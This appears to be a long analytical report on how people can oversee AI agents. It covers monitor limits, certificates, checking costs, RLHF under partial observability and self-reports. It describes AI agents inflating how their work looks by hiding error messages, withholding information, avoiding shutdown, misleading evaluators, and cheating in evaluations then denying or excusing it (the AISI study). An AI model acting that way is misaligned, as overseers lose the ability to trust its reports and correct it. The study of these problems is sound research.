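
The models may also be too pessimistic. Developers can train a system to be honest more directly than an employer can train a worker, and a system that always reports truthfully would not behave like Crawford and Sobel's sender. Even a small chance of honesty can matter. In a version of cheap talk described by Blume and colleagues, a few senders always tell the truth and a few receivers believe whatever they hear. Under a further technical condition, meaningless messages are then no longer an equilibrium. As these honest and trusting people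 become rarer, communication approaches the most informative report that the bias allows. With a bias of 0.1, however, the approver would still hear little more than "below 0.3" or "above 0.3."

She would also struggle to measure the bias. A customer can guess that a car salesman wants a sale, but nobody can infer an AI agent's bias from its role, and the bias may change from one version to the next. Blume and colleagues also discuss work by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken on receivers who do not know the sender's bias. In some of their equilibria, a sender who shares the receiver's interests can report bad news exactly but not good news, because a biased sender would want to give the same good report. An overseer who is unsure of her agent's bias therefore has some reason to give more weight to a red mark than to a green one.

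Unraveling depends more heavily on the agent's motives, because it assumes that an agent with good news would have disclosed it. An AI agent may leave a result out of a summary because it was told to keep the summary short, and then the approver can infer little from the omission about whether the result was good or bad. Treating every omission as bad news would lead the approver to block sound releases. A required list of results helps here too, because it prevents careless omissions as well as strategic ones.

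The forum post *Bayesian persuasion*, by an economist new to AI alignment, connects Kamenica and Gentzkow's model with concerns about persuasive AI. The model requires a defined set of possible states of the world, which one commenter said would be practically impossible to specify in most cases. This objection is strong for an AI system that advises a government on economic policy, but weaker for a release that the approver must either approve or block, though even there, calling it "safe" means ruling out thousands of possible faults.

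The arithmetic of the designed test doesn't depend on the agent's motives. If a test passes every safe release and three in seven of the unsafe ones, the approver will make 70 correct decisions out of 100, whether the agent designed the test to win approval, picked up the habit in training, or just forgot to test the payment page. To find out whether she has such a test, she needs to know how many unsafe releases it passes, and she cannot learn that from the agent's report that everything passed.

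## Verification: what can be checked without trust

To judge the agent's tests, the release approver needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's word. The record may not contain any, and if it doesn't, reading it more carefully won't help her.

### Runs that leave the same record

Suppose a company tells an agent to update service A, a program behind its website. The agent reaches the service through an alias, a short name that the company's network translates into a machine's address. The alias leads to service A on one run but to service B on another, where the agent overwrites the wrong program. The agent sends the same commands and gets the same replies both times, so the two logs are identical.

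*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to illustrate a short proof. Proposition 1 assumes two possible runs of the deployment that leave identical records, though the system keeps to its goal in only one. A monitor that reads only the record receives the same input from both runs, so it gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one. This holds for monitors of any size or design, and adding more monitors of the same record does not help, because they all receive the same input.

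Only information from outside the record can distinguish the two runs. In the alias case, a message that authenticates the machine's identity would be enough. Li and colleagues give a paper's bibliography as another example. An entry with authors, a title, a journal and a year can look the same whether or not the cited work exists, and only a literature search can show whether it does. They cite an audit of biomedical papers from early 2026, in which roughly one paper in 277 contained an invented reference.

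The approver usually has to settle for probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a green report should change her mind:

odds of a sound release after a green report = odds before it × P(green | sound) / P(green | faulty).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 80% of releases are sound, so the odds that a release is sound are 4 to 1. If the agent marks every release green, or marks 95% of both sound and faulty releases green, the ratio is 1, and she should still be 80% confident after reading the report. If it marks 95% of sound releases but only half of faulty ones green, the ratio is 1.9, and a green mark raises her confidence to about 88%.

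### How much the proposition rules out

When a sound run and a faulty run produce the same record, no monitor that relies on that record can be right every time, but it can still be very good. Suppose a certain clean record follows 95% of sound releases and 1% of faulty ones. The likelihood ratio is then 95, so seeing the record raises the approver's confidence that the release is sound from 80% to 99.7%.

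Real records are also large, which makes a false one hard to keep consistent. An agent that reported tests it never ran would have to account for the time they should have taken and the files they should have left behind. A statistical monitor can use details that are only somewhat more common in honest records than in false ones, even if it finds no contradiction. If a record contains 20 independent details that are each 1.2 times as likely in an honest record, they multiply the odds that it is honest by about 38.

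This reply is strongest against invented records, but in the alias case the agent invents nothing. Its log accurately records what it sent and received, so the log will be consistent however long it gets. The two runs differ only in network settings that the log didn't capture. The approver would have the same problem if the test server held an old copy of the customer database and the release failed only on recent customers' accounts.

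To estimate the probabilities that a statistical monitor uses, people also need past runs whose true outcomes they learned in some other way. Li and colleagues accept that such monitors can be useful, but they attribute the outside information to the design of the audit, in which people choose which runs to sample and supply the correct labels.

The proposition assumes that a matching pair exists, and Li and colleagues say someone must establish this for each deployment. A company can sometimes make the assumption false by recording more, clarifying the goal or restricting where the agent works.

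The proposition also does not show that the missing information has to come from people. A program can search the literature, and one machine can prove its identity to another. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human judgment is "ineliminable" in AI systems that serve human purposes. They reach this conclusion by adding the premise that only a person or institution with the right standing may set or revise the system's goal. Many people will accept that premise, but it concerns who ought to decide and would be just as plausible if every system kept a perfect record.

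Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can read an AI system's description and correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. Their proof uses a system that runs another program step by step and changes its goal if that program ever stops. Predicting whether the goal will change would require predicting whether the program stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do for every program. The result covers only an unlimited future. For the systems in the proof, anyone could check whether the goal changes within a fixed number of steps by simulating those steps. Li and colleagues take the result as a reason to keep checking a system while it runs rather than approve it once at the start.

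### Certificates

Evidence that can be checked without trusting whoever supplies it is called a certificate. To find the factors of 8,051, most people would have to try one divisor after another. But once somebody suggests 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, even if the suggestion came from a known liar.

A formal proof is a certificate too. A mathematician or a machine may have to search through a huge number of possible arguments to find one, but a fairly simple program can check it by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. A sound checker will not accept a proof of something that does not follow, whatever the prover wanted, so acceptance has an extremely high likelihood ratio. The overseer still has to trust the checker, but many people can inspect it, the same checker works for any number of proofs, and the AI system under oversight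 need not have written it.

The approver can sometimes get a certificate that a release is faulty, such as an input that crashes the program, which anyone can run to confirm the crash. A certificate that the release is sound is much harder to get, because no single input shows that all the others work. A signed test result does not qualify, since the approver has to trust the server that ran the tests and signed the result.

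OpenAI published a large set of certificates on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts came from an evaluation that gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

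Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worried about the proofs without a Lean version, which made up more than half of the total.

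A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that the accompanying paper makes the same argument. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company said that its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the written one.

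The certificate was for a different argument from the one in the paper. Hansen thought this mismatch was unlikely to be fatal, because he believed the Lean code does reflect a solution. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. But according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, mathematicians had spent weeks trying to follow the paper, partly because they took the certificate as a sign that the proof was worth understanding.

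The same model may write both the argument and its certificate, as it did for an earlier set of results that OpenAI released in August and described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. This is harmless for the steps inside a proof, because the checker tests every one. But if the model also writes the formal statement of the theorem, somebody has to read it and confirm that it matches the result OpenAI announced.

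Software has the same problem with specifications, the formal descriptions of what a program must do. A company might require proof that its payment page never charges a customer twice, but a page that never charges anyone would also meet that requirement. Li and colleagues identify this gap between the specification and what people intend as the main remaining risk for tasks that a machine can verify completely.

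Certificates also cannot establish facts about the world. A proof might show that a program correctly handles every database in a certain format, but somebody still has to check that the company's database has that format.

### Evidence the overseer cannot interpret

An overseer can have all the relevant evidence and still be unable to use it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated this with plagiarism. Suppose an AI system writes stories, and the overseer rewards original ones. The system has read a vast number of books and could take its plot from an obscure one. The overseer can read the whole story, but she might have to search everything the system has read to discover the copying, whereas the system needed only one book to do it. If she misses the copying, she rewards it, and training makes the system more likely to copy again.

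Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer who scores an agent's actions. The scores can contain errors, but the agent must not be able to predict where. Otherwise it can raise its score without doing better work. This standard is hard to meet even if the overseer is more intelligent than the agent. In the plagiarism case, the agent knows which book it copied, but the overseer cannot work out by intelligence alone which of ten million books to open.

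Unlike the two identical logs, a copied story and an original one differ in their text, so a reader with unlimited time could tell them apart. More reviewers can therefore help, for example by dividing the library among themselves. Software already makes word-for-word copying easy to find, although a borrowed plot in new words is harder to catch. Once someone finds the source, the overseer can compare the two passages in a minute. This is part of the appeal of debate, a method that rewards a second AI system for pointing out such faults. If researchers could read the model's internal states, they might also find signs that it was recalling a particular book.

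Some readers of OpenAI's manuscripts had a similar problem, even though they had the full text. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favorite problems. With a Lean version, he could have confirmed that the formal result was correct without understanding why.

### What checking costs

Checking an AI system's work may not be worth the money, even when an overseer can do it. Suppose a faulty release costs the company 1,000, and a check that finds every fault costs 5. If 1% of releases are faulty, each unchecked release costs the company 10 on average, so checking saves money. If only 0.1% are faulty, the average loss is 1, which is less than the cost of the check. Checking saves money only when more than 0.5% of releases are faulty, or more than about 0.83% if the check finds only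 60% of faults.

A company can spend less on verification by checking only some reports. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers a firm that knows how much its project earned and an investor who can find out only through a costly audit. If the payment depended on the firm's unaudited word, the firm would always report whatever earnings let it pay least, so the payment has to be a fixed sum when there is no audit. The best contract in the paper's basic model works like a bond. For example, a firm that owes 100 and earns 150 pays the 100 without an audit. If it earns only 60, it declares bankruptcy, is audited and pays less. It gains nothing by faking a bad year, because the audit would expose it.

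The investor thus audits only the reports that the firm could gain by faking. These are reports of low earnings, which may be uncommon. An agent that wants approval gains by faking green marks, and at most companies nearly every report is green. The approver can block a release marked red without checking the mark, but this saves her very little work. Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than a fixed rule about when to audit, which may help her more. His model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, but a software review may not.

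The company also has to motivate somebody to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of their research that Wharton produced with generative AI and then edited, calls this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

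Suppose the company cannot see how carefully the reviewer works and pays her a bonus whenever the final release turns out to be sound. Careful review takes effort equivalent to 5 for her, and it changes the result only when the AI has made a mistake. The effort is therefore worthwhile to her only if the bonus is at least 5 divided by the fault rate, and the company has to pay that bonus for nearly every release, because nearly every release is sound.

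| Fault rate | Average loss per unchecked release | Cost of careful review | Bonus needed per sound release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 5,000 |

At a fault rate of 1%, a check that costs 5 would prevent an average loss of 10 per release. But if the company can pay the reviewer only for sound releases and cannot fine her for faults she misses, it would have to spend about 500 per release to get that check done. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on whether the final outputs are correct, the required pay grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. This holds even if the company uses spot checks or compares reviewers with one another.

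This proof doesn't cover a bounty for each fault the reviewer catches. At a fault rate of 1%, a bounty of 500 would cost the company only 5 per release on average. At 0.1%, however, the bounty would have to be 5,000, and few people would read every weekly release carefully to earn it about once in 20 years.

Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes among the tasks and paying the reviewer for each one she corrects. If the company planted a known fault in 5% of releases, a bonus of 100 for each one found would cover her effort, however rarely the AI made mistakes of its own. The planted faults must look like natural ones, or she will learn to spot them and stop reading everything else. The bonus makes careful review worth her effort, but the review is still not worthwhile for the company at a natural fault rate of 0.1%, because it would spend 5 per release to prevent an average loss of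 1.

These results describe a reviewer who cares only about pay and effort. Many engineers also take pride in their work or would hate to let a serious fault through. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone will not keep people attentive when AI rarely fails, but this conclusion comes from economic reasoning rather than measurement. There is separate evidence that people are imperfect checkers. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

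Long tasks also need fewer checks when the AI is more reliable. Li and colleagues calculate how many steps an agent can take before the guaranteed chance that every step was correct falls below a chosen target. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, given that the earlier ones were right, its chance of getting all L steps right is p^L. With a target of 50%, an agent that is 95% reliable at each step can go 13 steps between checks, and one that is 99% reliable can go 68. With a stricter target of 90%, the 95% agent could go only two steps.

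All these calculations assume the fault rate is known. The company learned the rate by checking, and if it stops checking because faults are rare, it may not notice when a new version of the agent makes them more common. It could check one release in ten at random, at an average cost of 0.5 per release. But with one release a week, the approver would check only about five a year. If the fault rate rose to 1%, these checks would take nearly 20 years on average to find a faulty release.

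## Partial observability: training on what the evaluator can see

If the company trains the release agent on the approver's verdicts, a fault she misses can become more common in later releases, just as rewarding a copied story encourages more copying.

### How human judgments become a goal

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators compare pairs of outputs, or of complete runs, and choose the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a second program that predicts these choices and gives each output a score. They adjust the main model through repeated trial and error so that its outputs score higher. The evaluators act as overseers because their choices change how the system behaves.

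Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this process trains a system to do when evaluators see only part of what happened. Let s be a complete run. Its true return, G(s), is the total value of what happened in it by the evaluator's own standards. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average true return of the runs it produces. Lang and colleagues assume that an evaluator who sees everything prefers run s to run s′ with probability

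P(s over s′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(s) − G(s′)])),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better run. With enough of these choices, a learning program can recover the difference in return between any two runs, which is all it needs to find the best policy.

Now suppose the evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log, and several runs could have produced it. Her belief B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that she gives to each possible run s′ after seeing the log. She rates what she sees by averaging over those runs:

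G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

If the developers apply RLHF as though she had seen everything, the learning program uses G_obs in place of G. Let J_obs be the average of G_obs over a policy's runs. Training then favors the policy with the highest J_obs, whose runs look best to her, instead of the one with the highest J. The same is true of direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model.

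### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can rate a run too high or too low. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error E⁺ and an underestimation error E⁻ for each run:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

They write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for the averages of these errors over a policy's runs, and they define two failures by comparing a policy π with a reference policy π_ref:

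- π shows deceptive inflation if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The evaluator overrates it by more, and it looks better to her.
- π shows overjustification if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underrates it by less, but it does worse in fact.

Overjustification can look like good behavior because it often gives the evaluator more information. Lang and colleagues use the analogy of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student spends the full hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they have no time left to decide what to do next.

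Theorem 4.5 in their paper shows that at least one of these failures must occur when training on appearances picks a worse policy. Specifically, a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to a policy that maximizes J but not J_obs. The theorem assumes deterministic observations, meaning that the same state of the world always produces the same observation.

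The proof is short. For every run, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

The policy that training picks has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻, or both. A higher Ē⁺ with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ with the lower J is overjustification.

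The definitions don't require the system to intend anything. The theorem also doesn't predict how often training goes wrong, because the policy that looks best may also be the best. Lang and colleagues give an example in which training picks the right action even though the evaluator overrates it.

### A failed installation that leaves no trace

One of their examples concerns an agent that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only the installation log. The driver earns 1 point and a working copy of CUDA earns 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can also turn off error messages during the installation, and a failure hidden this way loses 5 + r points, where r reflects how much the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

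If the log mentions the driver and nothing else, the agent either stopped after the driver or tried CUDA and hid the failure. Let h be the probability that she gives to a hidden failure. A visible failure earns 1 − 5 = −4 points in total. A silent log earns, in her eyes,

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

The agent gains by hiding a failure whenever this is more than −4, that is, when h < 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. The table shows the averages for r = 1 when CUDA installs successfully half the time.

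| What the agent does | True average, J | How it looks if h = 50% | How it looks if h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with error messages on | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with error messages off | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The agent should try CUDA with error messages on. An evaluator who thinks a silent log is as likely to mean a hidden failure as not will train it to turn the messages off, because she overrates that policy by 1.5 points on average. If she is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, she will train it to leave them on. A stronger dislike of hidden failures lowers the threshold, to 50% if r is 5. When Lang and colleagues ran the training in simulation with many values of h and r, the learned behavior changed exactly where the formula predicted.

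The evaluator can also be too suspicious. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver and take its 1 point. With h at 90%, stopping still looks to the evaluator as if it is worth −4.4. Trying CUDA with error messages on averages −2.5, and the evaluator sees that value accurately, so training favors it. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which is overjustification.

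Less suspicion would not solve this problem. Turning off the error messages always looks better than stopping, because it produces either the same silent log or a visible success. So below the 83% threshold the agent learns to hide failures, and above it the agent learns to make pointless attempts. It does not learn to stop at any value of h, and the same is true whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third.

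Changing how the evaluator compares runs may not help either. In another of their examples, two actions lead to results that look the same to her. The better action occasionally fails to produce that result, while the worse one always does. If she favors the result, training picks the worse action because it is more reliable. If she disfavors it, training picks a third action that is also worse. No feedback she gives about the observations would make training prefer the best action.

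### When the learner knows what the evaluator believes

Developers could try to fix this by giving the learning program an accurate account of what the evaluator saw and believed. The program would then treat each choice as a judgment about the runs she thought possible. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true goal but sometimes leaves several goals that fit her choices equally well.

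A successful installation of CUDA produces the same log whether error messages are on or off, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks they are equally likely, a goal that gives 10 points to each fits her choices perfectly, but so does a goal that gives 20 points to success with error messages off and none to success with them on. An agent that learned the second goal would turn off the messages every time, even though the program had modeled her beliefs correctly.

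In general, B can be written as a matrix that converts the returns of all possible runs into the evaluator's average rating for each observation. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages out to zero whatever she observes. A second matrix, Γ, adds up the rewards for individual states to give the return for each run, and its image, im Γ, contains every set of returns that can arise in this way. Her feedback cannot detect a change that belongs to both sets. A goal G̃ therefore fits her choices exactly when

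G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ,

where c is a constant that makes no difference to which policy is best. Lang and colleagues call the intersection the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback identifies the true return up to that constant. Otherwise, even an unlimited number of comparisons of the same kind will not settle which goal is right.

A second example shows how im Γ can remove the ambiguity. An agent earns 1 point for installing Python and can then earn 5 more by installing NumPy, a mathematics package. A failed attempt loses 1 point and always leaves an error message. A successful one leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which loses 1 point because the evaluator doesn't want to read it. If the log mentions only Python, the agent could therefore have installed NumPy without asking for the long log, or not tried to install it.

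The learning program can still find the value of making no attempt. In other runs, a visible failure scores 1 point less than doing nothing. Because the program treats rewards as additive, it can infer that stopping after Python is worth 1 point more than a visible failure after Python. Given her belief about silent logs as well, it can then calculate the value of a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues tested the method with a simulated evaluator in four settings. They trained a reward model on the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of runs, then computed the best policy for that model.

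| Task and chance of success | Her belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | With her beliefs modeled | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Tries, errors off | Tries, errors off | Tries, errors on |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries, errors on | Stops after driver | Stops after driver |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops after Python | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
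| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs with long log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Standard RLHF failed to produce the best policy in any of the four settings, while modeling the evaluator's beliefs produced it in three. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results, because ambiguity remained in both CUDA settings. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck.

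Using the method on real people would be much harder. The developers would need to know each evaluator's beliefs, and nobody forms a belief about the whole state of a complicated computer system. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned goal, but only when there is no ambiguity. When there is ambiguity, a goal that fits the feedback can lead to even worse behavior than maximizing J_obs. They suggest alternatives such as letting evaluators see everything in a few expensive cases, or ask the model what it knows about the parts they cannot see.

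### Two limits of the model

The gap between J_obs and J disappears if the evaluator knows which policy the agent is following and updates her beliefs perfectly. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, an evaluator who knew that the agent always tried CUDA with error messages off would recognize every silent log as a hidden failure. She would rate the policy at 3, its true value, and prefer the agent that left the messages on. She could also work out the average result from the policy alone, without the log.

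Limited observation therefore causes harm here through mistaken beliefs, much as the approver in Bayesian persuasion does worse if she misunderstands the test. Lang and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic. A real evaluator uses the record to learn how the agent behaves, and training keeps changing that behavior.

The other limit makes the model too optimistic. The model assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world, which leaves out cases where the system itself tells the evaluator what happened. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing. The release report is another such case. An agent that writes its own report can describe a success, so it doesn't need an action that happens to leave a silent log.

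### Withholding by an assistant that shares the human's goals

In the cases so far, the agent hid information because training gave it the wrong goal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant with the right goal may hide information too. In the paper's model, a human and an AI assistant want the same outcome, but only the human knows her preferences at the start, and each may see things the other does not.

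They define observation interference as taking an action when another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who had the first could generate the second from it, but not the other way around. This definition excludes cases in which the assistant gives the human less information in order to get useful work done.

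An assistant that shares the human's goal often reveals more information. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she should not run it, so she gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she can run the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes if she responds optimally.

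They find three situations in which interference can help her:

1. The assistant knows something it cannot easily tell her. She asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. If it cannot send her a message, it can remove the incompatible versions from the list, and she will choose one that works.
2. The assistant needs to learn what she wants. She is choosing between two computers with fast ordinary processors, and the assistant disguises one as a computer with fast graphics chips. Her choice reveals which kind she prefers, which helps the assistant choose for her later.
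3. She makes mistakes. A full manual tells her which of two settings is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. She may choose more accurately after reading the summary.

The third incentive depends on how people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the same kind of formula as Lang and colleagues, in which a person errs more often when the options are close in value. In their example, the better setting is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the worse one is worth 0. With β = 1, a person who reads the manual gets about 3.86 on average. A person who reads the summary treats the better setting as worth 4, its average value, and gets about 3.93. The gain is small, and a person who made mistakes in a different pattern might do better with the manual.

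The shortened list in the first case would seem less informative to someone who didn't know why versions were missing. But if the human knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, she can learn something from it that she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, accounting for what the human can infer from knowing that policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, without interference in this second sense. But the human's policy may be implausible. In the second case, for example, she might have to choose a computer she likes less as a coded message about graphics chips.

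They also simulated a human choosing among five products, each with one quality that only the human could see and another that the assistant could sometimes see. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. Hiding products became more useful as the assistant knew more, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also destroyed the human's information about it. If the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products and in effect choosing for her.

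Finding that an agent withheld something therefore does not show that it has bad aims. The release agent might leave forty warnings out of its report because they would lower its chance of approval, or because they are harmless and would distract the approver from a serious one. The report would look the same in both cases.

She can look for evidence that separates these explanations. Emmons and colleagues prove that the first incentive disappears if the assistant can send messages freely, and that the first two disappear if the human can too. An assistant that could easily have written "I left out 40 harmless warnings" but didn't is therefore harder to excuse, although real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them. The third incentive does not depend on private information. It is the hardest to tell apart from manipulation because the assistant decides how much the human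 can handle.

The result also gives an overseer little reason to let an agent withhold information, since she usually cannot confirm that it shares her goals. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. Like a required list of test results, these measures would help whatever the agent's motive.

Shared goals do not guarantee that an assistant will accept correction either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that can let a human decide whether to switch it off. When the human sees everything, an assistant with the same goals has no reason not to let the human decide. When each side has private information, an assistant acting optimally for those shared goals sometimes avoids shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. Letting them communicate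 more never lowers their expected payoff, but a limited channel can make the assistant leave the decision to the human less often. An overseer therefore can't judge a new reporting channel just by whether it makes the assistant more willing to be switched off.

### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of RLHF on real evaluators. Wen and colleagues trained two open models with about seven billion parameters each, far weaker than the leading models of 2026. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was right.

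Wen and colleagues hired 35 people for the question task and 10 students with coding experience for the programming task. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and they earned more for correct judgments. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. For the question task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site.

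| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved outputs more often after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Reduced effort does not explain the rise, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made wrong outputs more convincing. When they trained on actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

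These evaluators could see the whole output, unlike the evaluator in the CUDA example, but time limited them, since few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. The experiment therefore tests a broader version of the theory, in which an evaluator misses part of the record because she cannot read all of it.

Later work has cast serious doubt on the findings. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. They argue that these bugs may explain a significant portion of the results. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

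The models in the 2024 study may still have misled the participants. But if faulty code produced those models, the percentages are weak evidence about the effects of ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead the people who give it. Emmons and colleagues cite a separate 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues as evidence that training on user feedback can teach language models to mislead.

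## Self-reports and reasoning traces as evidence

Overseers need to know how far they can believe self-reports from the AI systems that companies use now. Evaluators can test this directly by giving a model a task with clear rules, recording what it does, and then asking it whether it broke any of the rules. They can then compare its answer with the full record.

### Asking a model whether it cheated

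The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a comparison in July 2026. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview). Each model had to exploit security weaknesses in a simulated computer environment to find a "flag," a hidden string of letters and numbers. Every task limited what the model could attack and how, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. AISI counted it as cheating when a model took a shortcut to the goal that went outside those limits or that the rules explicitly forbade.

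A separate language model read each run, including the reasoning and actions, and labeled any cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran each model 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%, or about 67 runs. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so AISI thinks the rate depends substantially on how a company trained the model.

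The models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts when AISI asked about their conduct, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted an action but called it allowed, which AISI says may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. An overseer may therefore learn more by asking an agent which systems it used than by asking whether it cheated, since a list of systems doesn't depend on how the agent interpreted the rules.

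A denial from such a source is weak evidence. Suppose the release agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 14% of releases, admits half of these when the approver asks, and never admits to one it didn't take. If it denies taking a shortcut, the chance that it took one falls only from 14% to about 7.5%. An admission would prove that it took one. Even if the agent also falsely admitted to a shortcut in 2% of the releases where it took none, about 80% of its admissions would still be true.

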